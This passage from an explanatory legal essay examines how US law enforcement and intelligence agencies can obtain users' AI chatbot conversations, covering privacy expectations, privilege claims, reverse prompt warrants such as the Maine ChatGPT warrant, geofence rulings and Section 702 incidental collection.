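The email comparison may be weaker when a provider says it will monitor conversations. Warshak's provider had reserved the right to access customers' information where necessary to run and protect its service. The court said he could still expect privacy, just as hotel guests can even though cleaners enter their rooms. But it added that if a provider expressed an intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails, that might be enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable.

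OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that classifiers check users' conversations and that staff read some of them. OpenAI also says that it reports some users to the police. A prosecutor could cite these statements to argue that a user had little reason to expect his conversations to be private.

Some precedent supports the prosecutor's side. In *United States v. Stratton* (2017), a federal judge in Kansas held that Sony's terms for its PlayStation network, which reserved a right to monitor users, defeated a user's expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) drew on Anthropic's privacy policy to hold that a fraud defendant could not reasonably have expected his conversations with Claude to stay confidential. The policy told users that Anthropic collected prompts and responses, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.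 Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* describes similar reasoning in the copyright litigation, where Judge Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but stressed that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Neither Rakoff nor Stein was deciding a Fourth Amendment question, but a prosecutor could use the reasoning in both rulings.

Even *Chatrie* supports the government's position slightly here. Kagan doubted that users had truly shared their locations partly because Google's prompt did not explain how precise the records were or how the government might obtain them. If a company explains its monitoring candidly, its users cannot rely on that reason.

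OpenAI's own legal arguments may make it easier for the government to obtain users' conversations. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued in August that a user's privacy claims failed because she had consented to terms saying that her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". This is a natural defence to a civil suit, but the government would make almost the same argument in a criminal case.

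The best reply is that users can let a company check their conversations without giving up their privacy from the government. People who accept that software will scan their chats for bomb recipes have not agreed to let the police read about their divorce. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took this view of email in *United States v. Maher* (2024). It held that a user could still expect privacy from the government in his emails, even though Google's terms said it might review users' content. Kagan's reasoning in *Chatrie* also supports this view, since she asked whether users had shared their data in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it.

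The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* adds that a privacy policy is mostly a legally required notice, and that reading a notice is not the same as consenting. Every provider must obey a valid warrant, so every honest policy has to say so. If that disclosure were enough to defeat confidentiality, email and cloud storage would lose their protection too. The government's position also gives companies a perverse incentive to disclose less, because the company that disclosed its monitoring most fully would do its users the most harm.

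These replies are persuasive against the idea that monitoring opens the whole archive to the government. They are weaker for a conversation that a human reviewer has read, and weaker still for one that the company has sent to the police, because a separate line of cases lets officers look without a warrant at what a private party has already examined. The panel that Perkins Coie summarised saw another weakness in AI agents and third-party plug-ins, which may expose a user's data to several companies.

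Even when the police get a warrant, a defendant who had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his chats cannot use the Fourth Amendment to challenge the warrant as too broad. Without that check, a warrant that might have been limited to two weeks of messages about an invoice could cover three years of all his conversations.

### Claims of privilege

Attorney-client privilege separately protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Investigators generally can't use these exchanges, even if they obtain them with a warrant. The related work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation.

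Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, tried both. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and hiring lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on possible defence strategies, then shared them with the lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home under a warrant and seized documents and devices, which included about 31 records of his exchanges with Claude. The FBI did not get these chats from Anthropic, so *Heppner* does not determine what the government can demand from an AI company, although commentators sometimes list it with cases that do.

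Rakoff rejected both claims at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons in writing a week later. He found that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, the chats were not confidential, and Heppner had not consulted Claude to get legal advice, which it disclaims giving. The reports were not work product because Heppner had written them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant or translator sometimes does.

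In *United States v. Kim*, the government sent its demand to OpenAI itself. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, was charged with defrauding investors. On 15 June his lawyers asked the court to block the demand, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose privileged communications (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond while she considered the request. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to quash the warrant. She did not decide whether the chats were privileged, and Kim could still claim privilege over particular items later. A user in his position may therefore have to argue for privilege over individual conversations after the company has given them to the government.

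Civil courts have been more protective of people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT, calling such programs "tools, not persons". In *Morgan v. V2X*, a magistrate judge in Colorado agreed that work product can cover AI-assisted drafting, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a business dispute on similar grounds. These rulings do not clearly conflict with *Heppner*, since parties without lawyers do their own legal preparation, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without their direction. The test for losing work product protection is also more forgiving, as the New York City Bar Association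 notes, since it generally requires disclosure to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

#### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a new legal privilege for conversations with AI in general. The argument is that people now ask chatbots what they would once have asked a doctor or a lawyer, and that the law protects conversations with doctors and lawyers because people who fear exposure hold back. People who can't afford a lawyer arguably need the protection most.

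One argument against a privilege for chatbot conversations is that they lack what existing privileges require. Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that existing privileges all depend on "a trusting human relationship". In the lawyer's case, that relationship is with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline, whereas a chatbot has no licence. A general privilege would also be very broad. It would keep a judge from hearing relevant evidence even where police had probable cause, and it could hide a company's failures as well as its users' secrets. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats had been privileged, the families suing OpenAI might never have been able to show what the company knew.

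A narrower reform looks more defensible. Commentators cited by the New York City Bar Association would ask first whether the underlying information was privileged, and then whether putting it into a chatbot differs from putting it into an email or a word processor. That test would protect a client who uses Claude to organise notes for his lawyer, but not someone who asks it how to hide money.

### Checking a demand

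Suppose a provider receives a warrant for "all records" of one account since January 2023, in a fraud case about emails sent to investors between March and June 2025. The requirements in OpenAI's policy and the constitutional rule that a warrant must describe its targets specifically suggest a sequence of steps for the provider's review.

1. Check the authority. Confirm which court or agency issued the demand, that the named officer may serve it, and that the instrument is strong enough for the records it seeks. If a subpoena asks for chats, the provider should withhold them and produce only basic account details. Check also whether a court has forbidden the company to tell the user.
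2. Match the demand to a named account. An email address or account number will usually do, while a common name will not. A demand that describes a prompt and asks who typed it raises different problems and should go to senior lawyers.
3. Compare the dates with the alleged crime. Here the emails cover four months and the warrant covers more than two years before them. Investigators may have a reason to look at the planning stage, but they should have given it to the judge.
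4. List the categories. "All records" could take in uploaded medical letters, saved memories, risk scores and reviewers' notes. Produce only what the warrant specifies, and ask for clarification where it is vague.
5. Challenge overbreadth before producing anything. The provider can ask the investigators to narrow the demand, and go to court if they refuse. In *Chatrie*, as Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion, officers first sought further data and account details for all 19 devices in the initial results, and they cut the list only because Google insisted.

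## Searching all users' prompts to find an unknown person

In a reverse prompt search, police give the provider a prompt or a topic and ask which users typed or discussed it. When police have a warrant for a known user's account, the company opens only that account, but a reverse prompt search requires it to query everyone's conversations to identify the user.

Police have made similar demands of Google for years. They have used reverse keyword warrants to find out who searched for a phrase and geofence warrants to find out whose phone was near a crime scene.

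### Three ways to run the search

If investigators have the exact words, the provider can search stored conversations for them. This is quick if the provider has built an index that lists the conversations containing each word. Without an index, a program has to scan every stored conversation. Searching for an exact match to a long, unusual sentence will rarely identify the wrong person, but it will miss anyone who changed a word.

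A search by meaning would catch the paraphrases. Software turns each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the investigators' description, scores every stored prompt by how close its numbers are to the description's, and returns those above a cut-off. "How long does this poison stay in the blood" would score close to "could a coroner still find it after a week", but so might a toxicology student's revision question. A slightly lower cut-off could add thousands of people to the results, and a judge would probably struggle to set a sensible one in a warrant.

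Searching stored flags takes less work than searching prompts, because the flags already serve as an index. A company could answer a demand for every Ohio account flagged for poisons in May with a short database query on category, place and date. It already did the most demanding step, having software read every conversation, when it monitored for misuse. The search would also cover far fewer conversations. The earlier worked example had 7.3 million flagged conversations, compared with 300 million conversations in the 30-day window. A search that included old safety scores could identify people even when no record remained of what they had asked.

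The SCA lets a company ask a court to cancel a 2703(d) order that would impose an undue burden, but this defence is weaker if the search takes only ten minutes. Police might not need a warrant for flags if a court treated them as non-content data, but they would get a poor list of suspects, since most flags are likely to be false alarms.

### The Maine warrant

The first known demand of this kind relied on exact text. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a US federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify the person behind at least 15 dark web forums, some of which carried child sexual abuse material. The forums had 300,000 or more users, according to heise's *Precedent*.

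While chatting with an undercover agent on one of the sites, the suspected administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. Another exchange concerned a 200,000-word poem, for which ChatGPT had produced a sample in the style of Donald Trump about his love of the song "Y.M.C.A." These exchanges were unrelated to child abuse, but they could help identify him because nobody else was likely to have had the same ones.

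HSI put the text in an affidavit and obtained a federal warrant in Maine. After the court unsealed the warrant, Brewster (2025) reported it that October in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*. The warrant sought details of the user's other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and any payment data. OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The warrant appears to be under seal again, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

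Gizmodo also reported that the government had not asked for identifying information, because it believed it already knew who the man was. That is hard to reconcile with a demand for names, addresses and payment data. More likely, agents had identified him by other means and asked for the account details anyway. He had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he was too overweight for the military to hire him. Military recruiters confirmed what he said about his weight. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base in Germany. The case therefore shows that police can get this data from OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that they need it.

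In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), Pfefferkorn judged the warrant properly limited. The affidavit gave ample grounds to connect one user to the sites, and the demand covered only an account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. Including the responses makes identifying the wrong user much less likely, because chatbots vary their wording and two people who ask the same question will seldom get the same long answer.

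To find the account sought in the warrant, OpenAI still needed some way to trace a piece of text to the person who typed it. Pfefferkorn infers that it could also list every account that had entered a given prompt. This seems right, but one successful search does not establish how far back OpenAI can look or how much work it takes. The Maine prompts may have been recent enough to be outside the compressed archive that OpenAI, in the copyright litigation, called costly to search.

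OpenAI's policy requires a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A unique prompt arguably does this as well as an email address would, but the company would have to depart from its policy to answer a demand based on a topic. Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney, expects "a lot more warrants" like the Maine one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

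### One account or 50,000

Two invented cases show how much depends on the words of the demand.

In Hypothetical A, which involves a unique prompt, a blackmailer sends a victim a letter and boasts that a chatbot wrote it. Police ask the provider which account received that text as a response. One account matches, and the police had good reason to suspect its owner before they knew that person's name.

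Hypothetical B is a search by topic. A man dies of poisoning, and police think the killer researched the poison. They ask a provider with 100 million users for everyone who has asked how long the poison stays detectable. If 0.05% of users have done so, the list has 50,000 people on it. Even if the killer is among them, the chance that any one person on the list is guilty is 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. If the chance that the killer used this chatbot is only one in five, the figure falls to 0.0004%.

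Narrowing the search by place and date helps a great deal. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 live near the victim, and 4% of those asked in the month before he died. That leaves 20 people, few enough to investigate. But at least 19 of them are crime writers, students or worried parents, and the police now know what they asked. A provider that receives such a demand could at least count the matches and tell the judge the number before handing over any names.

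A warrant in Hypothetical A would fairly easily meet the Fourth Amendment's two requirements, probable cause and particularity (a specific description of what officers may search). In Hypothetical B, the police may have probable cause to believe the company's archive contains the answer, but not probable cause against any particular user. Much of the legal argument about reverse searches is over whether probable cause to search the archive is enough for a warrant.

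### Rulings on search engines and phones

The Denver police had a good case for using the method. Two months after an apparent arson killed five people, they had run out of leads and had no suspects. They had reason to believe that the arsonists had looked up the house's address beforehand, so they obtained a warrant for the IP addresses of everyone who had searched for it on Google in the 15 days before the fire. According to the Colorado Supreme Court, Google's list included five Colorado IP addresses, which led police to three suspects. Few people look up a particular private house in a two-week period, so this search was closer to Hypothetical A than to Hypothetical B.

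One of the suspects, Gavin Seymour, asked the courts to exclude the evidence, and the Colorado Supreme Court ruled on his request in *People v. Seymour* (2023). According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *People v. Seymour*, the court held that Colorado's constitution protected the privacy of his search history, even when the police could see only an IP address and not his name. It also found that he had a possessory interest in the history (a right to control it as his own) under both the state constitution and the Fourth Amendment. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked probable cause specific to Seymour, but still admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, complained in *Colorado Supreme Court Condones Law Enforcement Use of Dangerous Reverse Keyword Warrant* (2023)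 that the court had side-stepped the most important issues.

Police investigating a rape in Pennsylvania asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address. The state's supreme court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). The lead opinion reasoned that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, which they voluntarily give to the search company. On that view, the Fourth Amendment would not require a warrant. But *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument about location data six months later, and the reasoning in *Kurtz* now looks harder to defend. Even if that reasoning stands, the SCA would require a warrant for prompts, assuming the act covers chatbots.

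The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit took nearly the opposite view in *United States v. Smith* (2024), which concerned a geofence warrant in a Mississippi robbery. It held that such warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids outright. A general warrant lets officers search widely in the hope of finding a culprit, and hatred of British general warrants was a main reason for the amendment. Google had to check every account in its location database to find the few phones near the robbery, and the warrant named no suspect. (The court still let prosecutors use the evidence, because the police had acted in good faith.)

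#### Whom does the search affect?

A literal reading of *Smith* would make the Maine warrant invalid too, because OpenAI presumably had to check many users' conversations to find the one user whose data it produced. Monica Márquez made a similar objection in her *Seymour* dissent, writing that keyword warrants let police "rummage through the private search histories of a billion individuals", as quoted by the Denver Gazette.

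The best answer to this is that the police learn almost nothing about a person when a computer checks their conversation and finds no match. Providers already scan the same conversations for abuse. If the intrusion happens only when officers receive a result, the Maine warrant intruded on one person, for whom they had probable cause, and Hypothetical B would intrude on 50,000.

That seems a better place to draw the line, though it gives the government a lot of power. Police could decide after the fact what to take from an archive of everybody's private questions, and each request would look modest. Elena Kagan made a similar point about the two hours of location data in *Chatrie*. Officers could pick those hours from an "all-encompassing database", she wrote, and could use the same data to see who had attended a gun show or a political rally. A topic search could just as easily identify people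 who had asked about a protest. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant built on prompts about protesting, abortion or immigration status.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor whom Pfefferkorn cites, argues that the SCA probably does not authorise reverse searches. The act refers to records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which fits a demand for a known person's records more naturally than a demand to identify an unknown one.

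#### What *Chatrie* sent back

The U.S. Supreme Court left it to the Fourth Circuit appeals court to consider probable cause and particularity at each of the *Chatrie* warrant's three steps. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 phones within 150 metres of the robbery. Officers then chose nine to examine further, and finally obtained the names of three users. Okello Chatrie argues that the first step was a general warrant and that the later steps left too much to the officers' discretion. The government replies that it had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the crime.

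Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps invalid, because the warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" and gave no criteria for doing so. For three of the nine phones, the extra data showed trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital. Her criticism would apply with more force to a staged search of prompts, because Google could withhold names at the start, while a chat with the username removed may still mention the writer's employer, street or children.

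Orin Kerr, a law professor who supported the government, argued in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that a geofence warrant is not inherently general and can be valid if it is narrow enough in time and space. He thought Chatrie's warrant passed at the first step but found the second unclear. This test is reasonable for a crime scene, which has a location and an hour, but it helps less with a topic, because a demand for "questions about poison" has no natural limit and police may not know when the culprit asked.

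In new briefs, a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have since urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the court had set the case for argument by 20 October 2026. A ruling that the first step was valid would help a prosecutor defend a narrow prompt search, while a ruling like *Smith* would put even the Maine warrant in doubt.

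### From 982 warrants to 11,000

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, according to Pfefferkorn, they made up over a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Their use grew this quickly even though, as Kagan noted, it is uncertain how often the technique works.

Geofence warrants became more common partly because Google complied with them. As demands grew, Google agreed on a standard three-step procedure with law enforcement, which later investigators could copy. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber also received geofence warrants, but only Google is known to have responded. In July 2025, Google became unable to meet the demands because it had moved the data onto users' own devices. AI companies could start a similar rise by answering a few broad demands, particularly if they used a convenient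 search of safety flags to do so.

The comparison may fail, though, because almost every robbery happens where a phone might be present, and far fewer robbers discuss their plans with a chatbot. Detectives can also draw a geofence around a bank without knowing anything about the culprit, but to search prompts they must guess what the culprit typed. The constitutional risks are also clearer now than when police sent those 11,000 warrants, before *Smith* and *Chatrie*. Reverse keyword warrants would better indicate how prompt searches might grow, but Google's published geofence totals do not include them.

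## Intelligence surveillance and people who were not the target

Police who want a chat log usually have to connect it to a crime. US intelligence agencies can instead demand records to learn about foreign governments, terrorism or weapons programmes, and they often obtain the communications of people nobody was investigating.

The agencies have three main legal tools. A National Security Letter (NSL) is a demand for account records that the FBI issues without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) allows court orders against individual targets. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad through US providers without individual warrants.

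| Demand | Who approves it | What it can reach | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Letter | A senior FBI official | Identity and limited account records, but not prompts or responses | The FBI can forbid the company to reveal the letter if it certifies that disclosure would cause harm; the company can ask a court to review this |
| Individual FISA order | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Content and non-content data | The company must keep it secret; the target learns of it only if the government plans to use the results in a legal proceeding |
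| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under procedures the FISC reviews each year; no judge approves each target | Content and non-content data of foreigners abroad | As for an individual order |

Individual orders, Section 702 and national security letters (NSLs) differ greatly in scale. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates that individual orders covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US persons (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies). Section 702 had 349,823 targets, up from 291,824 the year before. The FBI issued about 8,900 to 11,200 NSLs a year from 2023 to 2025, but many may have gone to banks and credit agencies.

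### Section 702 after the June 2026 repeal

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 extended it to 20 April 2026. Before then, lawmakers disagreed about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans. They passed short extensions, the first for ten days, which moved the expiry to 12 June. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that both parties then helped defeat a further temporary extension. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026.

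The surveillance still continues because existing orders, authorisations and directives stay in effect until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The FISC reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this allows collection until 17 March 2027.

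Companies must still obey their directives and keep their legal immunity for doing so. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge the directives in court instead. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) found that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The FISC held in 2008 that directives under an expired predecessor law remained binding.

It is less clear whether the government could now send a first directive to a company that had none in June. The transition rules preserve directives already issued. But they also keep the old provisions in force for the March authorisation, and the government could argue that this includes the power to issue new directives.

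Unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need a separate FISA order for each target after March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that, as of 18 November, negotiators had not agreed whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, wrote that supporters wanted to use that bill even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

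The March order is still secret. The 2024 act gives the government 180 days to review significant FISC opinions for release, so the deadline for an order issued in March would have passed in September. In October, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misuse of Section 702 (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). Outsiders can't judge how serious the court's criticism was until the government publishes the order.

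### Is a chatbot company a covered provider?

The government can send Section 702 directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The definition includes both kinds of business that the Stored Communications Act covers, so the doubts about whether that act applies to chatbots also arise under Section 702.

A company that meets the definition for one product does not automatically meet it for everything it does. An unnamed company challenged a directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2022). In 2023, the court that reviews that court's decisions agreed that the law did not reach part of the company's service, according to ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023). The review court held that what matters is "the service being rendered-and nothing else about the provider", as quoted in emptywheel's *FISC Rules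 That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023). So Google would not have to hand over Gemini chats just because it also runs Gmail; the government would have to show that Gemini itself qualifies.

In 2024 Congress made this much easier to show by adding "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that transmits or stores electronic communications, or may do so. The exceptions are for places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. An AI company has access to servers that receive and store prompts and send back responses, so it easily fits the new wording if a prompt counts as a communication. Even if a prompt does not count, the same servers may hold emails that users uploaded or an agent fetched. The government could also approach the cloud company that owns the servers.

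Goitein (2026) complained in testimony to the U.S. Congress that the change lets the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Justice Department assured Congress in 2024 that it would use the new clause only for the type of provider in the earlier case, but that promise is not in the statute. S. 4082, a bill before Congress in 2026, would repeal the expanded definition.

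The text therefore probably permits a directive to a chatbot company, but there is no public information on whether any company has received one. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* states that the government can use FISA to request content, and reports 0–99 national-security demands for 2024, a range that includes zero.

### How an American's words become searchable

Incidental collection occurs when an agency lawfully gathers the communications of people who were not the target but appear in what it collected about the target. Under Section 702, it starts when the agency chooses a foreigner to target.

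An analyst picks a selector, such as an email address, and records why its user is probably a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. The information must fall into a category the FISC has approved, such as foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or, since 2025, the drug trade. The agency does not have to suspect the user of a crime, so a trade official or an engineer could qualify as a target.

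The provider then hands over the target's communications, including messages from Americans. ODNI counts targets but has not published a count of the Americans who appear in the targets' messages. Figures for a different FISA power, which covers business records, suggest how widely collection can spread from a few people. In 2025, orders aimed at three targets produced an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers.

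The agencies can generally keep material they have not yet reviewed for about five years. Minimisation procedures restrict how they use, keep and share information about Americans. For example, intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with "a U.S. person", although this does not remove the name from the underlying database. Officials who need the name must ask for it. The National Security Agency (NSA) revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, though ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about attempted attacks on critical infrastructure.

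FBI agents can search that database for an American's name or email address. The search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Since 2024, agents have also had to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The 2024 act also banned most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime.

The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports that FBI searches for US persons fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein objects that the FBI has failed to track all its searches and that the real number may be much higher. If she is right, the FBI may have cut back less than the published figures suggest. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, lists past searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

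### The Hasbajrami rulings

In September 2011, US authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. The government revealed only later that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, but eventually pleaded guilty again while keeping the right to appeal.

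The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the incidental collection in 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the court held that an agency lawfully collecting a foreigner's emails does not need a warrant to continue when it learns that an American is writing to him, even if it would have needed one to target the American directly. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), and the Tenth Circuit did so in *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021).

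But the Second Circuit treated a later search for Hasbajrami's name as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. It compared the stored data to a lawfully seized phone, which police still generally need a warrant to search. It also worried that making a vast store of messages searchable for information about people nobody had reason to suspect would make the programme look "more like a dragnet". The court sent the case back for a closer look at the searches.

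In February 2025 the district court held that such searches presumptively require a warrant. The government invoked an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies when getting a warrant would hinder urgent national-security work. The judge answered that the agents had searched over many months and that the government had not explained how a warrant would have hindered them. She still let prosecutors use the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. A second appeal was pending as of 26 March 2026.

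The FISC disagrees with the district court and held in 2024 that no warrant was necessary. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends that position by arguing that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully owns, such as when the FBI consults a suspect's tax returns. The comparison is weak, because a taxpayer knowingly sends the government a return about his own affairs, while Section 702 collection of an American's communications is lawful only if he was not the target. An agent who then searches for him by name is treating him as the subject of the inquiry.

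The practical objection to a warrant is more convincing. The government says that agencies often search for information about a US person as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not have probable cause. For example, an agency might want to learn whether foreign hackers have discussed a particular American hospital. Exceptions for emergencies and likely victims could address much of this objection, though critics point out that broad exceptions might leave the warrant requirement with little effect.

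### When the other party is a machine

According to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, Section 702 captures information on Americans only when a target is "talking to, or about" them. With email, an obvious example is an American who writes to the target. A target using a chatbot is talking to a machine, so Americans get into the record in other ways.

Many of the other people who appear in a target's AI conversations will be people the target writes about, such as a landlord or an ex-wife. Others will have written emails that the target pastes into a conversation. On a business account, a target may share a project with American colleagues, whose prompts are then stored alongside the target's. An agent that reads the target's inbox may also copy messages from Americans into the AI company's records without anyone selecting them.

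In a hypothetical case, Leila is an engineer at a state-owned shipping company in the Gulf. The NSA believes she may receive information about her government's purchases, so it tasks the email address she also uses to log in to an American chatbot. Leila has been arguing about a late delivery with Daniel, a parts supplier in Ohio. She pastes their thread of twelve emails into the chatbot and asks whether Daniel is lying and how she should reply.

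If the chatbot company is covered and receives a directive for Leila's account, it hands over the conversation. The agency then has Daniel's half of the thread, including his remark that his wife's surgery has put him behind, and the chatbot's suggestion that he is probably hiding a cash shortage. Daniel has never used the chatbot, and his email provider has received no demand.

An NSA analyst reporting on purchases by Leila's employer would probably call Daniel "a U.S. person", if the analyst mentioned him at all. Two years later, an FBI agent investigating illegal exports to the employer searches for Daniel's email address. The search returns the pasted thread because it contains the address. Leila may have deleted the chat, and the AI company may have erased its own copy within 30 days, but neither deletion affects the government's copy.

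Up to this point, the situation is similar to Leila forwarding Daniel's messages to a friend by email. Daniel took the risk that she would share them when he sent them to her. The Second Circuit's reasoning would probably cover the collection of his words, although that court was considering a target's email correspondence, not a copy the target gave to an AI system.

The comparison with email does not hold for people who never wrote to the target. If Leila had described a cousin in Chicago who was in debt, the cousin would not have communicated with anyone in the conversation. Although he took no risk by writing to her, he would probably have a weaker constitutional claim than Daniel, because the words were Leila's.

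Agencies also have more trouble recognising Americans in a chat than in an email. Software can check an email's address fields for people in the United States, but a chat has only one account holder, and anyone else appears somewhere in the text, perhaps only as "my supplier in Ohio". An agency can't mask the identity of an American it hasn't noticed. If the chat doesn't name him, a search for his name won't find him either, though software that searches by meaning might.

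A chatbot conversation also includes the chatbot's replies, which have no equivalent in email. The chatbot's guess about Daniel's finances is a new statement about an American that no human made and that may be false. If the chatbot saves the guess as a memory, the guess could shape later conversations that the government also collects. An analyst would need to know which parts of the record came from a person.

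Chatbots expose Americans to less incidental collection under Section 702 than email does. An American who asks a chatbot about his own debts is not corresponding with a foreigner whom the NSA could target. The government could incidentally collect that conversation under Section 702 only if a foreign target had access to it, for example through a shared workspace.

### Plain view in a criminal search

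Criminal warrants can also expose things investigators weren't looking for. Under the plain-view rule, officers conducting a lawful search may seize evidence of a different crime if its criminal nature is immediately apparent. The rule works fairly well in a house, where an officer looking for a stolen television has no reason to open a pill bottle, but in a chat archive an investigator may have to open hundreds of conversations to find the few about a fraud.

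Appeals courts have approached the same problem differently in computer searches. In *United States v. Carey* (1999), a detective with a warrant for evidence of drug dealing found an image of child sexual abuse and kept opening picture files to look for more. The Tenth Circuit excluded the later images because he had abandoned the search the warrant allowed. In *United States v. Williams* (2010), the Fourth Circuit reasoned that a warrant for a computer implicitly lets officers open every file, at least briefly, so anything they see is in plain view.

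The *Williams* approach would be especially intrusive if courts applied it to chat logs. A panel summarised by Perkins Coie described a chat history as a detailed catalogue of a person's "internal musings". The Maine warrant sought details of the user's conversations beyond the prompts that agents already had. If one of those other conversations had included an admission of tax evasion, investigators could have tried to use it under the plain-view rule. A judge can reduce the problem by limiting the warrant to certain dates and subjects, or by having a separate team remove unrelated chats before investigators see them.

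The FBI would find it harder to use the plain view doctrine to defend its searches of Section 702 data, because an agent who searches for an American by name does not come across that person's communications by accident.

### Government purchases from data brokers

Agencies can sometimes avoid legal process by buying data from brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. In letters published by Senator Ron Wyden in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, but not the content. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) quotes a June court brief in which civil liberties groups said that agencies gather Americans' data in bulk, partly through commercial purchases. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* warns that AI makes such purchases more dangerous because software can now analyse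 huge quantities of data.

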